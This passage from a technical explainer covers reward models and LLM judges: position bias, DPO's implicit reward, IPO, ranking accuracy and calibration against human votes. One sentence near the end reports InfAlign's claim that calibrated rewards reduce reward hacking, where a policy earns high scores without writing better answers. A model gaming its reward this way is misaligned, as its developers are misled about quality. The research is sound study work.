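A judge with a strong position effect can therefore look insensitive to quality. To test the formula, Liu and colleagues estimated position effects on one set of prompts and measured sensitivity, the change in a judge's log-odds per unit of quality, on another. For 15 judges, the formula predicted how much leaving position out of the fit lowered the estimated sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Including position effects can also change a ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, a fit without them ranked claude-v1 first, while a fit with them ranked GPT-4 first, as human votes did.

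### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write an explanation before giving a verdict, and the verdict's probability depends on that explanation. Suppose that 70% of a judge's explanations favour poem A and 30% favour poem B, and that the judge names the favoured poem with probability 0.99. Any single run gives log-odds of +4.6 or −4.6 for A over B. Across all runs the judge names A 69.6% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.83. To find this number, a researcher has to run the judge many times and count the verdicts, as with human votes.

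In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how much explanations narrow a judge's distribution over verdicts. They placed each verdict on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the distribution's standard deviation. When GPT-4o compared answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. A single two-way verdict with these standard deviations would have log-odds of about 5.5 and 12.4, respectively.

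*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict token after an explanation as a transcription of a decision the judge has already made. Asking for a single letter did not give a credible measure of the judge's doubt in that study either. The main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments, while the other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. Log-odds of 24 would mean a different verdict about once in 26 billion judgements.

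Explanations may still help a judge choose correctly. In the pairwise tests by Wang and colleagues, explanations raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%.

In *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge based on Qwen3-14B first gives a one-token verdict. It writes a reflection and then a final verdict only if the log-odds are between −5 and 5, which suggests it is unsure. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when the log-odds were further from zero. The researchers also trained the judge to revise its mistakes.

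| Benchmark | One-token verdict | Reflection when unsure | Reflection every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% |

The log-odds were also too large. A value of 5 implies a 99.3% chance of being right, so reflecting on the pairs above that threshold should have added at most 0.7 percentage points. It added 2.3 on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench. The log-odds were useful for sorting easy pairs from hard ones, but not as probabilities. These results don't show whether the log-odds match the frequency of human choices.

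### The optimal policy

A policy writes answers and does not compare them, so its preferences have to be worked out from what training did to its probabilities. In the standard method, developers maximise

average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the answers that the policy writes. Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

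The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If r is an answer's reward, dividing the objective by β turns it into the policy's average of r/β − ln(π/π_ref). Since r/β is the logarithm of e^(r/β), this is the average of

ln[π_ref e^(r/β) / π]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref e^(r/β) over all possible answers, and define

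π* = π_ref e^(r/β) / Z

These probabilities sum to 1. If we replace π_ref e^(r/β) with Zπ*, the objective divided by β becomes ln Z minus the divergence of π from π*. The term ln Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. It consists of the reference model's probabilities, reweighted in favour of answers with higher rewards.

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

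ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r_A − r_B)/β

### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in any comparison between them. The remaining term, β ln(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward. DPO substitutes it for the score in the usual reward-model loss and trains the policy directly on human choices.

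To read the log-odds from a trained policy, a researcher needs β and the probability of each complete text under both the policy and the reference model. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) is +2 for poem A and −3 for poem B. Training has made A about seven times as likely as before and B about one-twentieth as likely. The log-odds for A are

0.1 × [2 − (−3)] = 0.5

or a 62% preference. A researcher who wrongly assumed that β was 0.5 would get log-odds of 2.5 and a preference of 92%. If β is unknown, only the direction of the preference is certain, and if the reference model is unknown, even that is lost. The ratio itself exists for any two language models, including two base models that nobody has trained on preferences.

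Azar and colleagues show that DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then training a policy on it, even when people's choices do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Training may stop well before that optimum. The implicit reward then measures how far training has moved the policy, which may be less than the human choices would justify.

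### Why the probability of a text is not a preference

At the optimum, the policy's log-odds of writing A instead of B equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/β times the preference log-odds. The reference model's log-odds reflect length, common phrasing and everything else that affects how predictable a text is.

Suppose that, before training, the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write poem B as poem A, so the log-odds for A were −6.9. The log-ratios of +2 for A and −3 for B add 5, which raises the log-odds to −1.9. The trained policy is still nearly seven times as likely to write B, although its implicit reward is higher for A. To make the two poems equally likely, training would have to add 6.9, which at β = 0.1 requires preference log-odds of 0.69. Even a perfectly trained policy should therefore remain more likely to write B if fewer than two-thirds of people prefer A.

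*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the preferred text a higher probability than the other text. Most of the models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. The table gives results for AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair. The length-adjusted figures use each text's log-probability divided by its length. The optimum is the raw accuracy that perfect training would achieve, calculated from the vote shares and the reference model. The table gives its median over a range of β values.

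| Policy | Raw accuracy | Length-adjusted accuracy | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

Guessing would score 50%. The raw figures are lower partly because people tend to choose longer answers, which have lower probabilities. But adjusting for length brings the models only slightly above chance, so length does not explain the distance from the optimum. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reversed a ranking that the reference model got wrong, even on the training data. DPO can reduce its loss without reversing the ranking. In the two-poem example, the loss on a vote for A has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, but B is still the more probable text.

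These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may rank pairs better. A policy with low ranking accuracy may still write good answers, because the two texts in a pair may be unlike anything it would write. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the rate at which judges preferred the policy's own answers. Once the policy had moved far from the reference model, the two measures tended to move in opposite directions. The accuracy of the implicit reward is a separate measure. In the example, the implicit reward ranks the poems correctly, but the raw probabilities do not.

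### What training does with large log-odds

Dividing by β makes the optimal policy extreme when preferences are strong. If 90% of people prefer A to B, the odds are 9 to 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's relative odds of A and B by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If 70% prefer A, the multiplier is about 4,800.

A factor of 3.5 billion is not that large for long texts. Its natural logarithm is 22, so 32 extra tokens with a probability of one half each would cancel it. The problem is that the factor grows very fast with the preference. Raising the preference from 90% to 99% multiplies it by a further 26 billion.

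Azar and colleagues trace this growth to the use of log-odds. Their general objective gives each answer a value Ψ(p), where p is the probability that people prefer it to a rival drawn from the comparison data. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average value of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of its rivals. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the best policy, so this objective has the same optimum as standard training and DPO. In effect, both maximise the average log-odds of winning. Raising a win probability from 98% to 99% therefore adds as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 67%.

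When everyone prefers A to B, the log-odds are infinite and the optimal policy never produces B. This holds for every β, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. Small samples create the same problem even when the wider population disagrees, because a few votes often all favour the same response, and a single vote always gives an observed preference rate of 0 or 1.

The problem should be milder with a separate reward model, because such models usually underfit unanimous votes and give finite margins. DPO does not train a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem in DPO with three possible answers and one vote on each pair. One answer won both of its comparisons, and DPO moved almost all the probability to it at every penalty strength they tried.

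The experiment gave each answer its own adjustable number and ran for 18,000 steps. A language model uses the same parameters for every text, and developers stop training much earlier. This may be why real policies can fail to reverse a ranking even when the theory predicts a reversal by a factor of billions.

### A bounded alternative

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win probability instead of the log-odds. An answer's reward is then its average probability of beating a rival answer, which cannot exceed 1.

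Suppose A and B are the only answers, both are equally common as rivals, and everyone prefers A. An answer has a 50% chance against itself by convention, so A's average is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and B's is 0.25. The difference is 0.5, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by e^(0.5/β). This factor is 148 at β = 0.1 but only 1.65 at β = 1. If the reference model were evenly split between the answers, the policy at β = 1 would choose A only 62% of the time. A larger β penalizes departures from the reference model more strongly, which keeps the policy closer to it even when preferences are certain.

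| People who prefer A | Factor with log-odds, β = 0.1 | Factor with IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 70% | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | Infinite | 148 |

The same β sets a different penalty strength in each method, so how each column grows is more informative than its absolute values. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, a higher reward always means a higher average win probability, so the two methods favour the same answers and differ only in how much they change the policy.

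IPO subtracts the rejected answer's log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), from the chosen answer's. For each vote, it moves this difference towards 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1. The log-ratios of +2 and −3 already differ by 5, so IPO would not change them if the votes for A were unanimous, whereas DPO would keep widening the gap.

This also changes what the log-ratios mean. If the policy was trained with DPO, β times the gap, 0.5, is the log-odds of a 62% preference for A. If it was trained with IPO, the same 0.5 is a difference in average win probability, which with two equally common answers implies that everyone prefers A. Anyone reading preferences from a policy therefore needs to know which loss was used to train it.

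*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) bounds the effect differently, using a target that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by that answer's average win probability. A reference model split evenly between the two answers above would move to 75% for A. The method has no adjustable penalty, but repeating it pushes the outputs further towards the preferred answers.

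In the original paper, Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with only three or four possible answers and left language models to future work. Their argument that log-odds can cancel the penalty does not depend on language model tests, but the small examples cannot show how much a bounded reward improves a real chatbot.

### Utilities from a model's own choices

Researchers can also fit utilities to a language model's own choices, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* does with pairs of tasks. The method needs only the choices, so it would also work when the model's probabilities are unavailable. The fit assumes Thurstone's normally distributed noise, so a utility gap has to be converted to a probability with the normal cumulative distribution function before calculating log-odds.

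The study randomised the order of the two tasks. This stops position from favouring particular tasks, but a strong position effect would still shrink the fitted utilities, for the same reason that averaging over orders shrinks a judge's log-odds. The pool of tasks had less influence on the results. When the researchers left out each of the five source datasets in turn, the new utilities for the remaining tasks correlated with the original ones at 0.93 or higher.

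The utilities depended heavily on the persona, the character the prompt told the model to adopt. The researchers fitted separate utilities for Gemma-3-27B's default assistant and six other personas. The highest correlation, between a mathematician and a strategist, was 0.51. An "evil" persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. A single set of utilities for the model would hide these differences. Each fit also has its own zero point and unit, so a wider spread of utilities does not show that a persona has stronger preferences.

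To test whether the utilities correspond to anything inside the model, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts them from a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. Its predictions for unseen tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. In Gemma, varying the sign and strength of this change moved the probability of choosing the first of these tasks from about 1% to about 99%, or from −4.6 to +4.6 in log-odds. The intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen.

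The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls this internal representation "largely shared" across personas, while the full paper claims only that some of the information transfers. The weaker claim fits the results better. A probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of only 0.24, although this was well above the correlation of −0.15 between the assistant's utilities and the evil persona's. When the researchers instead created a sadistic persona by retraining Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe predicted its utilities no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.10.

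## Testing a reward model against human log-odds

The logistic training loss treats a reward model's margins as the log-odds of human choices. A researcher can test whether this holds by comparing the margins with people's choices on new pairs. Suppose large groups of readers judge four pairs of answers, and 55%, 70%, 80% and 90% of them prefer the first answer in the respective pairs. One reward model has margins half as large as the human log-odds, and another has margins three times as large.

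| Readers who prefer the first answer | Human log-odds | Halved margin | Tripled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 (implies 53%) | 0.60 (implies 65%) |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 (60%) | 2.54 (93%) |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.69 (67%) | 4.16 (98%) |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.10 (75%) | 6.59 (99.9%) |

Both models give the majority's answer the higher score in every pair, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher rates them equally. Training on their scores would still produce different policies, because tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing by three the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

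### Accuracy, log loss and calibration error

Accuracy is the share of human votes that went to the answer the model scores higher. Log loss is the usual training loss, averaged over votes the model did not train on.

For the pair whose votes split 80 to 20, the tripled margin implies a probability of 98.5% for the first answer. Each vote against that answer has a loss of 4.17, which raises the average loss to 0.847, worse than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for each answer.

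Expected calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The table gives all three measures for the four pairs, assuming unlimited votes and a random order of answers.

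| Model | Accuracy on single votes | Log loss | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 73.75% | 0.531 | 0 |
| Halved margins | 73.75% | 0.565 | 10.1 |
| Tripled margins | 73.75% | 0.763 | 15.2 |
| 73.75% for the majority's answer in every pair | 73.75% | 0.576 | 0 |
| Perfect, except that it reverses the 70% pair | 63.75% | 0.616 | 10.0 |
| Coin | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |

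Even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.531, because people disagree. Only the excess over that comes from the model's errors, and it is 0.034 for the halved margins and 0.232 for the tripled ones. Exaggerating the log-odds raises the loss much more here than understating them.

A model can have zero calibration error without distinguishing close pairs from lopsided ones. This is true of the model that gives 73.75% to every majority answer, and of the coin. A calibration error of about 10 points can come from halved margins or from a reversed pair, and only the halved margins are easy to correct. Log loss penalises all of these faults, but its value alone is not enough to identify which one is present.

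Small samples also inflate calibration error. If a bin contains 50 votes and the true rate is 70%, the observed rate will typically differ from it by about five percentage points, so even a perfect model would seem miscalibrated by that amount.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

No model can match individual human votes more than 73.75% of the time on the four pairs. The best strategy is always to pick the majority's answer, which wins 55%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the votes, an average of 73.75%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same limit as a disagreement score, the chance that a reward function and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different answers. The lowest possible score here is 26.25%.

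The highest possible accuracy rises if each label combines several votes. A perfect model would match the majority of three voters 80.7% of the time, the majority of five voters 84.1% of the time, and the majority of unlimited voters every time. An accuracy of 74% could therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on how many votes each label combines.

Estimating the ceiling requires repeated votes on each pair, and the estimate is too high when there are only a few. If five people judge each of the four pairs, the larger side averages 78.8% of the votes, because chance often makes a close pair look lopsided. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs with five raters per pair, reports a ceiling of 74.1% and sensibly recommends publishing it beside a model's accuracy. The paper describes this as one rater's agreement with the majority of the other four, but its formula is the larger side's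 share of all five votes, which includes the rater's own. On a 3–2 split, the formula gives 60%, while comparing each rater with the other four gives 30% if ties count as half, because the three majority raters each face a 2–2 tie and the other two are outvoted 3–1.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's to score the model. If the model still beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a sign of leaked labels or a faulty ceiling, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

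When human agreement is low, even a good test may not separate the models. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) measured how often individual listeners agreed with a clear majority about which of two synthetic voices was better. They agreed 88.7% of the time for recordings with obvious faults but 76.4% for modern commercial systems. The researchers also split the fifteen listeners for each commercial pair into random halves, which chose the same winner only 53% of the time.

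### Regressing votes on margins

A regression can separate some of the faults that log loss combines. The researcher collects several votes on each pair, shows the answers in random order, and fits

log-odds that people choose the first answer = intercept + slope × margin

by maximum likelihood. The pairs must be new to the reward model. If its margins are correct and position has no effect, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. The slope is 2 for the halved margins and one-third for the tripled ones. A slope above 1 means that the model understates human preferences on average, while a slope below 1 means that it overstates them.

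Estimating the slope does not require many votes. With 1,000 votes spread evenly over pairs like the four above, the standard error for the halved model is about 0.13, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.74 to 2.26. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs would be enough for the slope, but estimating the ceiling or identifying which pairs the model gets wrong requires repeated votes on the same pairs. Votes on the same pair share that pair's error, so the researcher should resample whole pairs when calculating the uncertainty.

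Suitable data are hard to find. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets record each annotator's choice on shared items. It used 292 comparisons from MT-Bench that both the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts had judged. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual items, although their votes ranked the six models identically. A reward model could therefore fit one group's log-odds better than the other's. More data are available if the test doesn't require annotators' identities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derived vote shares from four public datasets of about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each.

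The intercept measures the effect of position. The order of the answers does not affect a reward model's margin, so a non-zero intercept points to a position bias in the human votes. An intercept of 0.3 means that people choose the first of two equally scored answers 57% of the time. A judge model's own position bias also affects the intercept, with the opposite sign. With a slope of 1, the intercept is −0.6 if the judge adds 0.7 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first and people add 0.1.

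This reading holds only if "first" refers to the position people saw. Many datasets instead store the preferred answer in a fixed place. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item always comes second, and plots of predicted against observed preference cover only half the probability range. The outcome never varies in such data, so the regression would push the intercept towards infinity. If nobody recorded the original order, the researcher can leave out the intercept and still estimate the slope.

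The last step is to look at the residuals, the differences between the votes and the fitted probabilities. If the order of the answers is random, averaging the residuals by topic hides errors, because an error in favour of an answer counts as positive when that answer comes first and negative when it comes second, so the errors cancel. To check for length bias, the researcher can put the longer answer first in every pair. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and the fitted model predicts 68%, the reward model overvalues length or something that accompanies it. For topics, fitting a separate slope to each is more informative. Slopes of 2 for mathematics and 0.5 for poetry could produce an overall slope near 1, even though the margins would be wrong for both.

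### What rescaling can repair

Dividing the tripled margins by three lowers the log loss from 0.763 to 0.531, the best possible value. Doubling the halved margins also lowers the loss to 0.531. Rescaling works here because the only fault in these models was that every margin was off by the same factor. It leaves accuracy unchanged because multiplying by a positive factor cannot change which answer has the higher score.

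For the same reason, rescaling cannot correct a reversed preference. One model in the table has the right margins for three pairs but −0.85 instead of 0.85 for the 70% pair. Multiplying its margins by the best factor, about 0.69, makes all its predictions more cautious. This lowers the loss only from 0.616 to 0.602, and the model still picks the minority's answer in the 70% pair.

The example also shows that a slope below 1 does not prove that the margins are too large. Three of the four margins were exactly right, and the regression shrank them to reduce the error from the fourth. Researchers should therefore look for reversed pairs before interpreting the slope as an error of scale. This requires repeated votes, because even a perfect model's predictions would differ from a single vote 26% of the time on pairs like these.

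More flexible methods have the same limitation if they only convert margins into probabilities. A fitted curve that always rises with the margin can correct exaggeration at the extremes, but it keeps the order of the answers. Adding other information can change the order. For example, if the residuals show that the model overvalues length, a term for the difference in length might move the better answer ahead. Otherwise the reward model needs new training data.

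### Noise in the human estimates

Many studies report the correlation between a model's predictions and human judgements. Correlation does not depend on the scale of the margins, so margins that are half the true human log-odds and margins that are three times as large as the log-odds both have a correlation of exactly 1 with them.

Sampling noise in the votes also lowers the correlation. Suppose that a test contains many pairs with preference rates of 55%, 70%, 80% and 90%, in equal numbers and with the majority's answer first. Even a perfect model's predictions would have the following correlations with the observed vote shares:

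| Votes per pair | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

The limit on the correlation is the standard deviation of the true rates divided by the standard deviation of the observed shares. It depends on the choice of pairs as well as the number of votes. If the order of the answers were random, the true rates would range from 10% to 90%, and the limit with five votes would be 0.82. Correlations from different datasets are hard to compare unless the papers report the limit for each.

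*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look, shows how much noise in human ratings can limit a model's correlation with them. The highest attainable correlation with the average rating was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. It was 0.737 for the number of ratings actually collected, and the model reached 0.262. Noise therefore explained part of the gap between the model's score and a perfect correlation, but the model accounted for most of it.

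Squared error has a similar problem. If a model predicts q for a pair with a true preference rate of p, its expected squared error against the observed share of n votes is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The second term is sampling noise. With five votes on each of the four pairs, it averages 0.035, so even a perfect model has an expected measured error of 0.035. The tripled margins have a true error of 0.026 but an expected measured error of 0.062. Halpern and colleagues note this bias in error measured against a finite set of votes. The noise adds the same expected amount to the error of every model tested on the same votes, so it does not bias comparisons between them. To estimate the true error, a researcher can subtract p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from the measured error on each pair, where p is the observed vote share and n is the number of votes on that pair.

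Log-odds calculated separately for each pair are even noisier, and can be infinite when the panel is small. The regression avoids both problems by using the votes themselves as the outcome. Using estimated human log-odds to predict the margins instead would bias the slope towards zero, because random error in a predictor weakens its apparent effect.

### Tests against a correct answer

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which most prompts have four candidate answers, one designated correct. They treated each model's scores as utilities and used Luce's formula, weighting each answer by e^(score), to calculate the probability that each answer is best. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The appendix prints the formula without the exponentials, presumably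 as shorthand, since scores can be negative. The researchers pooled the probabilities for all four answers to each prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and calculated the calibration error. They excluded prompts with several correct answers and two models whose training did not produce Bradley–Terry scores.

Models with lower calibration error tended to have higher accuracy, but the two rankings differed. The relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, such as a required format. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small mistake can make an answer wrong in the last two categories, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well there.

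*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) found a similar pattern on the original RewardBench. Its baseline model had 69.6% accuracy and a 26.7% calibration error. Two versions of the paper's method reached 81.0% and 90.9% accuracy, with calibration errors of 10.6% and 5.2%.

Both tests measure whether a model's confidence matches correctness, which can conflict with matching human preferences. Suppose the designated answer is always correct, but only 70% of people prefer it because the error in the other answer is hard to spot. A model that predicts 70% is perfectly calibrated to people but underconfident about correctness. Neither test used repeated human votes on each comparison as its target, so neither could distinguish calibration to people from calibration to correctness.

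The RewardBench 2 result also concerns choosing the best of four answers. Thies and colleagues prove that a model calibrated for one kind of choice may not be calibrated for another. In one of their examples with three items, a model correctly predicts that each item has a one-third chance of being ranked first, but gives one item a two-thirds chance of beating another when the true chance is one half.

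### WildReward

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model without comparisons. They took real conversations with chatbots and used another language model to classify what users wrote after each answer, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After removing unclear cases, they had 186,000 answers labelled on a four-point scale. WildReward predicts the probability that an answer exceeds each of the first three levels, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities.

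The resulting margin is a difference in expected rating, not log-odds. It cannot exceed 3, so treating it as log-odds would cap every predicted preference probability at 95%. Peng and colleagues therefore fitted a slope and an intercept to half of the RM-Bench Normal benchmark and measured calibration on the other half. WildReward's calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an earlier reward model.

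These figures show how well the margins predict correctness after adjustment, but give little information about the raw margins. Another result in the paper suggests that the raw scale is far from log-odds. Accuracy was 87% on pairs with a margin above 0.2, which made up about half of the pairs. If the margins were log-odds, a margin of 0.2 would imply 55% accuracy.

RM-Bench has one chosen and one rejected answer for each comparison, with no repeated votes. The test therefore does not show whether WildReward gives an answer a 60% chance of being preferred when people split 60 to 40 in its favour. The adjustment was also specific to this benchmark, and another mix of prompts might need a different slope.

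### Judges trained on preference distributions

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judge models to output the share of a population that would prefer an answer. They compared two ways of using 50,000 annotations. The first collected ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts and trained the judge to output the observed share. The second collected one vote on each of 50,000 prompts and trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the judge's output probability and the vote.

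A single vote is always 0 or 1, but a reward based on squared error still encourages the judge to state the true share. If the judge states q and the true share is p, the expected squared error on one vote is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The judge controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. Li and colleagues also tried a reward based on log loss, with probabilities limited to between 0.001 and 0.999, but it performed worse.

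The researchers tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. "Rescaled" means they multiplied the log-odds by a single factor, chosen on separate data.

| Method | Squared error | Agreement with majority | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 12.9% |
| Verdict probabilities, rescaled | 0.084 | 80.7% | 8.3% |
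| Trained on shares of ten votes | 0.097 | 83.1% | 9.7% |
| Trained on single votes | 0.076 | 87.1% | 8.8% |

Rescaling cut the squared error by more than a quarter without changing agreement with the majority. Training on single votes improved both. For Gemma, simple rescaling had the lowest calibration error, although the paper claims that its methods beat the alternatives on every measure. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on single votes had a lower calibration error than rescaling, 10.2% against 15.3%. Sampling noise from using only ten votes per pair adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so most of the remaining 0.076 is the model's own error.

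Shrinking log-odds can seem to reduce position bias without making verdicts more consistent. In the same experiment, rescaling left the share of pairs on which Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders at 79.6%, but the average mismatch between the probabilities from the two orders fell from 0.191 to 0.124 because rescaling moved all the probabilities towards 50%. Training on single votes raised the share of consistent verdicts to 89.3%. An adjustment similar to a single intercept barely helped, which suggests that the bias was not a constant that one correction could remove.

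The main weakness is that Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, produced the votes instead of people. The results therefore show that a judge can learn another language model's distribution of preferences, not a human one. Li and colleagues also ran a separate test on PandaLM, where three human experts judged each of about 1,000 pairs. The Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the experts' majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Because the test reduced the three votes to a majority label, it measured accuracy rather than the match to human log-odds.

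Halpern and colleagues represent a distribution of preferences with an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is calibrated if the weighted share of models that score one answer above another equals the share of people who prefer that answer. Calibration depends only on the order of each model's scores, so rescaling them doesn't affect it. They prove that the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows no faster than 1/ε. In their experiments, such ensembles had lower error than the best possible single reward function, for which the share is always 0 or 1. That comparison ignores the probabilities that a single model's score margins imply.

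### Calibration against Chatbot Arena

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with many human votes, pooled by chatbot. The study used reward models to score chatbots' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a public collection of prompts. For each pair of chatbots, it averaged σ(margin) over the questions to get the reward model's predicted win rate. It calculated the human win rate from the chatbots' Elo ratings in Chatbot Arena. The "mismatch degree" is the gap between the two rates divided by the human win rate of the chatbot people prefer. If people prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y 40% of the time and the reward model predicts 70%, the mismatch degree is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

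Five reward models had mismatches between 0.16 and 0.64 when comparing a preference-trained version of Gemma-2-9B with GPT-4o-mini. Reward models also tended to overrate other chatbots trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared training data or methods may be responsible.

They corrected the scores by adding the same constant to the score of every answer from the overrated chatbot, so that its predicted win rate matched the human one. The constant works like an intercept for position, except that it depends on which chatbot wrote the answer. They then labelled 20,000 pairs using the adjusted scores and retrained each reward model on them. For the model with the largest mismatch, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%, compared with 70.0% after retraining on unadjusted labels. For the model with the smallest mismatch, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 66.0%.

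The mismatch reflects both favouritism and errors of scale. On the four pairs, margins three times the human log-odds predict an average win rate of 88.9%, while the human rate is 73.75%. The mismatch is 0.21, even though the model favours neither author beyond exaggerating what people already prefer. Adding a constant to the margins would correct the average but not the slope.

Averages can also hide errors on individual pairs. If people prefer X's answer 90% of the time on one question and 50% on another, a reward model that predicts 50% and 90% has no average mismatch. Results by topic can help reveal such errors. For the reward model with the largest mismatch, the mismatch was 0.89 on factual questions but 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning. Using a separate constant for each topic raised its RM-Bench accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single constant in the same experiment.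 However, if the human rate was the overall Elo figure, some of the difference between topics may reflect differences in what people prefer.

The adjustment may also have overcorrected for style. In the pairs labelled by the original reward model, emoji appeared 2.38 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.61. For bold text, it fell from 1.24 to 0.87. Voters in the French arena, however, slightly favoured both features. Comparing residuals with human votes on the same answers would show whether the adjustment went too far, but Elo ratings do not include those votes.

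### Calibrated rewards in InfAlign

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibrated" in a different sense. Their calibrated reward is the chance that an answer scores higher than a random answer from the reference model to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. If a poem scores higher than 80 of every 100 poems the reference model writes, its calibrated reward is 0.8, whatever the raw scores were.

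This calculation uses only the reward model's own scores. It removes differences of scale between prompts, and Balashankar and colleagues report that it reduces reward hacking, in which a policy gains a high score without writing better answers. Using the calibrated reward directly gives the same objective as identity preference optimization, with comparisons based on the reward model's scores in place of human preferences. The method then transforms the calibrated reward to suit how developers will use the policy, such as generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

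The calculation uses no human votes, so a calibrated reward in this sense need not match human preference rates. If the reward model gives padded answers high scores for their padding, they keep their high rank. Two reward models that rank every answer identically have the same calibrated rewards, even if one has margins six times as large, as with the tripled and halved margins.

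## Comparing reward models with one another

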